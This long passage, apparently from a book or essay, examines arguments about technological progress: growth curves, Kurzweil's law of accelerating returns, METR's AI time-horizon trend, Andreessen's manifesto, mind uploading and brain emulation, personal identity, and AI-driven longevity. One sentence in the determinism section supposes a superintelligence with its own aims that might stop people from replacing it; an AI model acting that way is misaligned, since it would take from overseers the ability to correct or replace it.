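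The method does not work, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit used. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so if Adams had counted in months, the Electric Phase would have lasted five years. The Ethereal Phase would have lasted under eight months, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

Adams was half playing, and he offered the scheme for physicists to correct. He thought the limit might bring a long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning to steam. In 1904 he had even considered that the human mind might reach its limits of growth as a vegetable does, and coal's growth did later reach a limit.

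### Why growth with a limit looks like growth without one

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. If it starts at x₀ and grows at rate r, its size at time t is:

x(t) = x₀e^(rt)

Logistic growth begins in the same way but slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling, K. Its graph looks like a stretched letter S, so people often call it an S-curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)e^(−rt))

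A quantity of size x grows at a rate of rx if its growth is exponential and rx(1 − x/K) if it is logistic, where K is its ceiling. At a hundredth of the ceiling, logistic growth is 1% slower than exponential growth from the same size. It is only 10% slower at a tenth of the ceiling, but 50% slower at half, where the difference is obvious.

The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and at first double about once a year. The second has a ceiling of 1,000.

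| Years | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

For five years the two curves are almost identical, and a small measurement error would hide the gap. Six years later they are clearly different. The early part of a curve contains very little information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one, which is a more exact form of Malthus's point about the sheep.

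Drawing an S-curve through early data is no safer than drawing an exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that internet use in the United States has since passed 90%. Modis at least knew that the share of people online cannot exceed 100%, whereas for most technologies nobody knows the upper limit.

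### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Ray Kurzweil argues that progress continues even though every technology eventually reaches a limit. Each technology follows an S-curve and levels off as people exhaust its potential. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic published by Edge, he wrote that overall growth stays exponential because innovators keep switching to a new "paradigm", meaning a new kind of technology that does the same job. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) contrasts it with the old expectation that the future will be much like the present.

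Kurzweil's best example is computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In another piece for Edge, he counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing. The first four were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Whenever one approached its limits, engineers moved to the next. The telescopes that Malthus wrote about fit the same pattern.

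Unlike Adams, Kurzweil explains why the process should speed up. People use each generation of tools to make the next one. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he recalled that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers had computers work out many of the details. He expected the acceleration to continue when technology took full control of its own development. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, gives his two best-known predictions, that by 2029 AI will do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it, an event he calls the Singularity. The 2029 date seemed outlandish to most people when he first gave it but no longer does.

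If each new technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every ten years, overall progress is tenfold per decade, however sharply each technology levels off. Growth slows if the next technology has a ceiling only twice as high or takes thirty years to arrive, and there is no guarantee that a successor will arrive just because the old technology has leveled off.

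Computing is also a favourable example, because anyone who picks a successful technology and traces its predecessors will find an unbroken chain of successes. Aircraft got faster very quickly from 1903 to the 1960s, but airliners today cruise no faster than they did then. Engineers did develop the next technology, the supersonic airliner, and it carried passengers for 27 years, but airlines gave it up because it burned too much fuel and made too much noise.

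Kurzweil applies the law not only to computers but to the whole history of life and even the universe. The evidence is much thinner there, because it depends on counting milestones, and people remember far more milestones from the last century than from any century of the Stone Age. Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole history of progress is the middle of one large S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long progress will take to level off. If so, the law gives us no reason to rule out a levelling-off.

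Evidence also suggests that keeping up the pace takes more and more effort. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. On that estimate, a field must double its researchers about every 13 years to keep advancing at the same rate. Adams had noticed something similar, reckoning that the number of minds "engaged in pursuing force" had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. Such progress can be very steady, but only while somebody keeps paying for more researchers. AI systems that can do research might do the extra work far more cheaply, which is the best argument that Kurzweil's feedback is about to get stronger.

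### What METR's trend can tell us

The most discussed curve in AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

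A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. If that continued from 27 hours, models would reach about 270 hours after one year and 2,700 after two, which is more than a person works in a year. If the horizon instead had a ceiling of 270 hours, the models would already be at a tenth of it, but growth would be only 10% slower, with a doubling time of about 4 months instead of 3.6. That difference would be very hard to detect from a handful of models. Yet after two years the horizon would be around 250 hours, less than a tenth of the other forecast.

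I made up the ceiling of 270 hours, and there is some evidence against one so close. Under logistic growth, the percentage rate of increase can only fall. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, so the rate has gone up. That could still happen below a ceiling if companies were spending faster or had found better training methods, but we wouldn't expect it from a single technology nearing its limit. Growth could also be faster than exponential, if AI speeds up AI research or if a model that can do a month's work needs few new skills to do a year's.

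The trend shows that AI has improved very quickly on substantial software tasks, and it makes a few more doublings a reasonable forecast for the near future. Anyone who expects progress to stop soon ought to say what will stop it. The trend is much weaker evidence about what will happen after ten more doublings. A time horizon of 27 hours also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. The model fails half the tasks of that length, and much of an employee's work has no answer that a computer can check, although METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. A time horizon does not measure whether anyone will be better off because of what a model can do.

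### Does technology develop by its own logic?

People who think a curve will continue whatever anyone does usually hold some version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Both optimists and pessimists can hold this view. Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor writing in Palladium Magazine, writes that the French philosopher Jacques Ellul thought technology was on a fixed path towards less human freedom. Kevin Kelly, who is far more hopeful, compares all technology to a single evolving organism.

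The determinists have a point about invention. Technologies build on earlier ones, so once the parts exist, several people are likely to put them together. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would still have had telephones if one of them had given up.

It is much harder to show that society has to adapt in a particular way. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighboring Germany, which had the same technology available, closed its last reactors in 2023. Zimmerman cites the biologist Jerry Coyne, who argued against Kelly that evolution depends on chance and circumstance. If technology does evolve like living things, that dependence is a reason to doubt that its path is fixed.

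A more serious argument for inevitability relies on competition. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who helped to popularise the idea of the Singularity in 1993, argued that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would do whatever it took to build them first. On this account, the outcome depends on rivals who don't trust each other rather than on the technology itself. Such races can be very hard to stop, but an agreement that the rivals could verify might slow this one.

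Zimmerman concludes that people remain in control because they can always build something new. If the machines turn us into cogs, he writes, we can build other cogs or a different machine. That has mostly been true of looms and power stations, which do not try to stop anyone from replacing them. It may not be true of a superintelligence with aims of its own.

### The argument of the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

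The best-known recent statement of faith in progress is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm. Andreessen wrote it as a creed of some 108 short statements, many of which begin "We believe". Readers have tended to mock or admire the tone, but there is an argument underneath it:

1. Societies that do not grow stagnate and decline.
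2. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology.
3. Populations are growing more slowly and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology.
4. Free markets find and spread useful technology better than planners do.
5. Material growth makes human lives better.
6. AI can make people far better at solving problems of almost every kind.
7. So people should develop AI as fast as they can, and slowing it down will cost lives.

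Economists would accept much of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", especially the claim that long-run growth depends on technology. The statistician Nate Silver said he agreed with 84% of its statements, though he objected to Andreessen's dismissal of existential risk. Andreessen also wants people to push technology forward deliberately, so that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns will come true. This is sensible advice if progress depends on effort, but then accelerating returns are not a law, because a law would hold without anyone promoting it.

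He doesn't adequately support the step from material growth to human good. He argues that abundance frees people to choose how to live, and that this more than makes up for the choices they lose to machines. This is often right, since a family with running water and a washing machine has more hours for other things. But whether people gain this freedom depends on who owns the machines and what the law allows. In the 1790s the cotton gin made it much faster to clean cotton, and American planters responded by enslaving more people to grow it.

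Andreessen also wrote that there is no material problem, whether caused by nature or by technology, that "cannot be solved with more technology". Protecting the ozone layer, which looks like a success for his view, took a treaty as well as new chemicals. Chemists found substitutes for the gases that were destroying the layer, but companies adopted the substitutes widely only after governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out.

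Andreessen's most striking claim is that slowing AI would kill people, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He is probably right that people would die. If AI will lead to cures, some people will die waiting for them, and anyone who proposes a delay should admit this. But a delay might also save lives by making AI less likely to kill everyone. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths. About eight billion people are alive today, so if the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 8,000, it would save as many lives on average as it took. Andreessen needs to show that the risk is smaller than that, or that delay would not reduce it, and he does neither.

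Even in medicine, delay has saved people. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but American families largely escaped. Most drugs don't do such harm, and slow approval of good ones does kill people. But we can't tell whether delay would help or harm just from the fact that a technology might save lives. We could also slow the most powerful general AI systems while hospitals keep using AI to read scans.

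The word "murder" is a stretch in any case, because most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to hurry a rescue. By Andreessen's standard, an investor would also be a murderer for funding a social network when he could have funded malaria vaccines.

### The critics and the record

Héctor Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), one of the more systematic attacks on this outlook, describes a cycle of beliefs. People come to see social problems as technical ones, so they look for a technical fix. They assume that it must be better than the alternatives, and any success it has strengthens their faith in the next one. In the paper's example, a school that treats learning as output to optimise may buy laptops and AI tutors when its pupils need more time with good teachers.

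Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that leading figures in AI published between 2017 and 2025, and found a wide range of views. Enthusiasm for technology as the answer to social problems generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, and the writers often acknowledged a risk only to propose more technology as the remedy. But a study of how executives write cannot show whether the remedies work. He defines the doctrine as excessive trust in technology, so we need other evidence to decide how much trust is excessive.

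The optimists' best defence is the record of the past two centuries. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Average income worldwide has risen more than tenfold. Malthus complained that believers in progress treated overpopulation as a distant problem, while he thought it was already pressing. Since then the population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion, and people on average eat better than they did in his day. Condorcet had predicted that a smaller piece of ground would produce more food, and farmers proved him right. Anyone who predicted general decline over this period would have been wrong, and that deserves a lot of weight.

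The record gives less support to the idea that progress is automatic. During the HIV epidemic, life expectancy in several southern African countries fell by ten years or more. Effective drugs had existed since 1996, but most patients there could not afford them until campaigners and cheaper manufacturers forced prices down and foreign governments helped to pay. Life expectancy then recovered. The recovery depended on the drugs, but people had died for several years because they could not get them. Danaher's point that devices alone guarantee nothing applies even to these drugs, which are one of the great successes of modern medicine.

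The record of the past two centuries is weakest as evidence about extinction. People can consult it only because humanity survived, and it would have survived either if the risks were small or if it was lucky. A long run of better harvests and healthier children is good evidence about farming and medicine, but it includes no case of people building something more intelligent than themselves.

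## The argument that machines can make us immortal

Condorcet expected medicine to keep lengthening life, but he was sure people would still die. Some later writers hoped to end death, and increasingly looked to machines to do it. Their best-known proposal is mind uploading, copying the organisation of a brain into a computer in the hope that the person will live on there.

### From raising the dead to replacing the brain

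Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, believed that humanity's common task was to bring back everyone who had ever died. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who thought God wanted people to carry out the resurrection themselves, using science. People would collect the scattered particles of their parents' bodies and put them back together. The parents would do the same for their own parents, and so on back to the first human beings. The earth could not hold them all, so Fedorov wanted people to settle other planets.

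Fedorov had a serious complaint about progress, which was that Condorcet's happy descendants would live off the work of people who had suffered and died, and would do nothing for them in return. But his remedy, resurrecting the dead by gathering their atoms, was hopeless. The atoms of a dead body end up in soil, plants and other people, so the same atom may have belonged to two ancestors. A rebuilder could use fresh atoms, since one carbon atom works as well as another, but would still need to know how the original atoms were arranged. That information is gone for nearly everyone who has died.

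In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and has to give up either his body or his life. "After all it is brain that counts," Bernal wrote. Surgeons put the man's brain in a short, rigid cylinder, where an artificial heart and lungs supply it with fresh blood, and connect its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal thought the operation might routinely follow an ordinary life of 60 to 120 years. It would postpone death by three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, until the brain cells gave out.

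Bernal saw two ways to go further. Electrical links could join several brains into a compound mind, which would take in new members and keep the memories of the old ones as they died. People could also replace the cells of a brain with artificial parts. He wrote that replacing a cell "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness", but he gave no argument for this. He thought his scheme, or something like it, had "about an even chance" of happening.

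Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described such a replacement in detail in *Mind Children* (1988). People often call his procedure neuron-by-neuron, although the surgeon works through the brain in thin layers:

1. The patient lies awake, with only her skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens it and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on her brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and picking up the signals that pass between neurons.
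3. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, gives it the same inputs as the tissue, and adjusts it until the outputs match.
4. The patient presses a button that lets the program's signals override those of the tissue. When she is satisfied that she feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent.
5. The surgeon removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything, and starts on the next layer.
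6. Eventually the skull is empty and the computer is running the whole mind. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient opens her eyes in a new one.

Moravec also expected machines to replace humanity as a whole, but a person could want this operation and reject that future.

### What the argument assumes

Moravec's story makes uploading feel plausible, partly because nothing dramatic happens at any one step. But it takes for granted most of what a sceptic would dispute. The argument behind it has five premises:

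1. A person's mind is a pattern in the brain, and it doesn't matter which particular atoms make up the pattern.
2. Instruments can read the pattern from a brain.
3. A machine can run it.
4. Whatever runs it is conscious.
5. That conscious being is the same person.
6. So a person can outlive their body by moving to a machine.

Even if all the premises are true, "immortal" is too strong a word for an uploaded mind. Computers break, and the electricity to run them costs money. An upload with backups in several places might still face a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing every copy at once, in which case it would last 10,000 years on average.

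Patternism is the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern runs. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Moravec's version: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." Some biological evidence supports this view. Brain cells replace most of their proteins within weeks, and nobody thinks a person dies in the process. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes up with the same memories and character. The memories must therefore be stored in a lasting physical structure, which a good enough instrument might be able to read.

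The New Atlantis essay objects that bodies are part of who we are. A machine self would think faster, never forget and have different senses, and it might be as thinly connected to the original person as an adult is to the baby in an old photograph. The essay concludes that uploading could well mean "the death of the self". But this is mainly an objection to improving the upload, and engineers could instead run it at ordinary speed, with a simulated body and an ordinary memory. The essay is right that a brain depends on hormones and signals from the rest of the body. Moravec's own definition referred to the process "in my head and body", so the pattern may include much more than the brain.

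### How much of a brain can anyone read?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Uploading requires a very faithful emulation.

Researchers have made the most progress with small animals. The table combines the report's findings with more recent work. A connectome is a map of every neuron and the connections, or synapses, between them.

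| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in several animals | Zigzag crawling and simple responses to the surroundings |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Some control of eye movements, and swimming along with a moving background |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in a female brain; 166,700 in a male brain and nerve cord | Complete | Which neurons respond to a stimulus, and circuits for feeding and grooming |
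| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Resting activity in a simulated cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tests of computing capacity at close to human scale, with simplified neurons |

Nobody has yet produced a full emulation of the worm C. elegans, even though researchers published its wiring in 1986. One reason is that the wiring does not determine what the signals do. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and others activated worm neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that crawls but cannot yet learn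 or find its way by smell.

The amount of work is also a problem for larger brains. Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At that rate, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, but at that price a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Better AI should reduce this a lot further, since AI is steadily taking over the work of tracing neurons and checking the results.

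AI is less help in collecting data on both a brain's wiring and its activity. To map the wiring, researchers kill the animal, fix its brain with chemicals and cut it into extremely thin slices. They have to record the activity while the animal is alive, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Moravec's surgeon gets both kinds of information from the same living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain infeasible in mammals for the foreseeable future. They hope researchers can instead learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry.

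Large simulations can give a misleading impression of progress. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), a partner in the project, calls it a "virtual copy". The model has the general organisation of a mouse cortex, but it cannot be a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, since nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole one.

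The same caution applies to "digital twins" of human brains. Zhang (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that an international team had built nearly 7,000 of them from brain scans. Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions of roughly a billion neurons each. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. These models may be useful for studying disease, but they do not contain anyone's memories.

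In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food next to a flickering digital brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. When the fly's leg touches sugar, for example, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few output neurons, which Eon's staff picked by hand, and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separate software controls the legs, which a real fly does with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord. Someone could replace the brain model with a few simple rules, such as grooming when there is dust, and the video would look much the same.

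A team at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. After training, the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceding that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) had already called it a work in progress. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed standards of success. A convincing test would have to include situations the designers did not prepare for and compare the model with the particular fly it came from.

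### Imitating the dead

A much quicker approach works from what a person wrote and said rather than from their brain. In 2016 the software developer Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died, and several companies now sell similar services. Kurzweil had a similar chatbot built from the writings of his father, a conductor who died in 1970. Fedorov believed that sons have a duty to resurrect their fathers, and he might have seen this as an attempt to fulfil it.

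These chatbots are simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may capture the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would contain the trace of the memory, if there was one. The diary also holds far too little information. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would take more than 12 terabytes to describe at one bit each. A million-word diary takes about six megabytes, two million times less.

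That comparison is a little unfair, because human brains have a great deal in common. A language model learns much of what they share from other people's writing, so the diary only has to supply what was different about its author. Moravec suggested a variant of this approach, a computer that a person would wear for most of their life. It would watch and listen until it could imitate them, and take over when they died. Such a computer might fool all their friends, but it would have to guess at whatever they never showed anyone. Moravec also defines a person by the process in their head, which a mimic need not share, so a chatbot that imitates a dead father may comfort his daughter without extending his life.

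### Would the machine be conscious?

The claim that a machine could run a brain's pattern is probably the safest of the five premises. As far as physicists know, a computer with enough computing power can approximate what a brain does as closely as anyone wants, although the physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single advanced chip is already fast enough to simulate a simplified mouse brain but has too little memory.

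It is much harder to tell whether the result would be conscious. A perfect emulation would behave as the person did, so it would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Moravec's button has the same weakness, because if the program sends the same signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference even if she has lost part of her experience.

In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers strengthened the argument from gradual replacement. If replacing neurons with chips destroyed experience, it would do so either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron could end all experience, which is hard to believe. If the loss were gradual, a patient halfway through the operation might see only a faint pink while sincerely describing a bright red, yet reason normally about everything else. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that a rational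 person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concluded that the experience would stay the same.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind through brain damage insist that they can still see. They usually have other mental impairments too, so they are not quite like Chalmers's patient, but they do make his conclusion less certain. Supporters of integrated information theory also reject his conclusion. They hold that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and that an ordinary computer would have almost none, however well it simulated a brain. John Searle made a related point when he said that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and nobody knows whether consciousness is more like a storm or a calculation. If it is more like a storm, engineers might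 still be able to build a different kind of machine that was conscious.

### Would it be you?

Suppose a scanner destroys a woman's brain while reading it, and a technician runs the resulting program on two computers. Both copies remember her childhood, and neither has a better claim to be her. But they are clearly two people, since one could learn Spanish while the technician switches the other off. They cannot both be her, because then they would be the same person as each other. Yet if neither is her, then starting the second copy killed her, because a patternist would say that she would have survived if the technician had started only one.

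The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted something close to this, arguing that a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues them, as long as there is no tie. Whether the woman survives then depends on what a technician does in another room. Some patternists say instead that both copies are her, just as a novel exists in each of its printed copies. But unlike a copy of a novel, a person in one computer can suffer without the other feeling it.

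Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He thought people who care about surviving have reason to want someone in the future to have their memories, intentions and character as a result of the life they are living now. Normally only one future person has this connection to us, so we confuse it with identity. The woman with two copies has this connection to both, and Parfit thought it would be absurd to count a double success as a failure.

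Many people still feel that a copy's survival does nothing for the original. In another of Parfit's cases, the scanner leaves the original alive. If that happened to the woman, she could sit up and talk to her copy. Suppose a doctor then told her that, because the copy was doing well, he was going to give her a lethal injection. She would surely object, and the copy's long future would be little comfort. But this copy is just as good as one made by a scanner that destroys the brain, so it is hard to see why dying a few minutes earlier, during the scan, would have counted as survival.

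Patternists reply that she and the copy have already begun to diverge. By the time of the injection, she has had a few minutes of experience that the copy lacks, and her death would destroy only those minutes. They compare this to sedation, when a patient may chat with the surgeon and remember nothing afterwards, yet no one thinks that somebody has died. This answer is consistent, and it explains why the destructive scan might be better, but it commits patternists to telling the woman that she has very little to fear from the injection. Someone who thinks the original matters will object that the sedated patient survived because she woke up in the same body.

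Moravec's slow transfer may be less frightening than a sudden one, but it does not settle whether the resulting machine is the patient or a copy. It seems to avoid the difficulty because there is never a second person during the operation. However, the surgeon could keep the tissue he removes and put the brain back together afterwards. The rebuilt brain would have a strong claim to be the original patient, which would make the machine a copy, even though the patient felt just as continuous throughout the operation.

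No experiment can settle this either, since every copy will report that it survived. Parfit's view is probably the best defence of uploading, but it also weakens the reason to want it. He wrote that once he stopped believing in a deep fact of identity, his own death seemed less bad to him. For someone who agrees with him, having influenced people who will remember them may already provide a little of what an upload would.

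Someone unsure whether patternism is true can still consider what they would lose if it were false. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that a healthy person should refuse destructive uploading because they would be betting decades of life on a disputed theory. A patient with a week to live would risk far less, so even a small chance that patternism is true might make the scan worthwhile, provided the upload would have a life worth living. Judging by Zanichelli and colleagues' account of the science, such a patient could for now only hope to preserve the brain and wait.

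### Is this religion in another form?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that hopes like Moravec's borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his view, which he calls "Apocalyptic AI". In his account, Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware, and feel alienated from a world in which brains learn slowly and bodies die. They look forward to a glorious new world of computation, which they expect people to enter by uploading their minds. Geraci also compares the idea that technology will create a paradise on earth before machines take over from biological life with the thousand-year reign of Jesus before the final destruction.

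The three texts support him to different degrees. Fedorov borrowed the structure knowingly, since he set out to fulfil a Christian promise. *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015) notes that Bernal was a committed Marxist, but Bernal saw the connection himself. He wrote in his first chapter that as religion gave way to science, a utopian future for the species was replacing the soul's hope of paradise. Moravec fits less well, because Christians traditionally hope for the resurrection of the body, which Fedorov wanted and Moravec was happy to discard. Believers also have God's promise that the new world will come, and Kurzweil's nearest equivalent is his law of accelerating returns.

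The likeness still helps to explain why people find uploading attractive and may accept weak evidence for it. Bernal warned of this when he distinguished "the future of desire" from "the future of fate" and said that human reason had never learnt to tell them apart. The reaction to Eon's fly suggests that he had a point. People who badly want to live forever should check the claims about brain scanning and personal identity especially carefully, just as people whose religion already promises eternal life should check their reasons for dismissing those claims.

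In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. Thelot finds the same six stages in religious prophecy and in talk about AI (a corrupt world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia), and notes that people have predicted the end of the world more than 200 times. But much the same stages fit the campaign against smallpox, which had epidemics, urgent warnings, heroic doctors and finally a world without the disease. People also told stories about flying, and gave their gods and angels wings, for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, so the myth of Icarus was not a good reason to dismiss the Wright brothers.

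The long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust confident dates given with little evidence. But we can't use it to judge whether a scanner can read a memory, or whether a copy of a woman's brain would be her. Critics of uploading have to show that one of the premises is false, or that nobody has given enough reason to believe it. They can find plenty of support for this in the worm's wiring and the case of the two copies.

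Thelot also asks who would be saved, which would matter even more if uploading worked. Fedorov wanted to bring back everyone who had ever lived, including people too poor or obscure to leave any record. Uploading could save only people whose brains someone had scanned or carefully preserved. That excludes nearly all of the dead and, at close to present costs, nearly all of the living.

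## Longer life as a reason to accept AI risk

Most people who hope AI will help them live longer expect it to speed up medicine and keep their bodies healthy, rather than to upload their minds. Descartes had a similar hope when he wrote that enough knowledge might free people from the weakness of old age. But people who look to superintelligence for that knowledge, unlike Descartes, would be getting it from something that might kill everyone, so they have to ask how much risk a longer life is worth.

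### A century of medicine in a decade

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for AI's medical promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay with the same title as the critical account of Kurzweil's ideas. He argues that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. One example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that someone clever enough to make the right connections could already make hundreds of such discoveries. If AI systems worked as biologists, planning experiments as well as analysing data, he thinks they could make these discoveries at least ten times faster. Medicine would then advance as far in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100. He doubts that AI could speed up progress a hundredfold,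 because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

Amodei expects AI to end most cancer and nearly all infectious disease, and to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He writes that people might then reach "escape velocity" and live as long as they want, though biology may not allow it.

Kurzweil has for years promoted the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. A woman with 25 years left would still have at least 25 left a year later, and this could continue for as long as medicine kept improving at that rate. He expects people to reach this point in the early 2030s.

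Medicine is currently far slower. In the United States, life expectancy at 65 rose from about 14 more years in 1950 to just under 20 in 2019, a gain of about one month per year. If discoveries came ten times faster, the gain could reach about ten months per year, close to escape velocity, but only if they lengthened lives as reliably as past discoveries did.

Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. This assumes that life expectancy doubles each century. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) instead treats the trend as a steady gain of about three months a year, which would bring global life expectancy to 91 by 2100 and to 150 only in the twenty-fourth century. At that rate, fitting a century of progress into a decade would raise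 life expectancy to about 100. Even that may be too high, since medicine can't repeat the gains it made by saving children.

### Limits to life and the first AI drugs

Demographers disagree about how much longer people can live. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied some of the longest-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 this century, unless scientists find a way to slow ageing itself. Curing diseases one at a time has a limited effect because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Someone cured of cancer at 85 will probably die of something else fairly soon. Olshansky once estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy.

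Other demographers point out that predicted limits have often been wrong. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year since 1840, repeatedly passing supposed limits. A 2018 study of very old Italians found that the risk of death stops rising at around 105, when it is about 50% a year. If so, human lifespan has no fixed maximum, but only about one in a thousand 105-year-olds would live to 115.

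None of this refutes Amodei, because the record doesn't include a drug that markedly slows human ageing. But it does show that his forecast depends on finding one. He points out that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. He also notes that some turtles live for 200 years, but this doesn't show how a human could.

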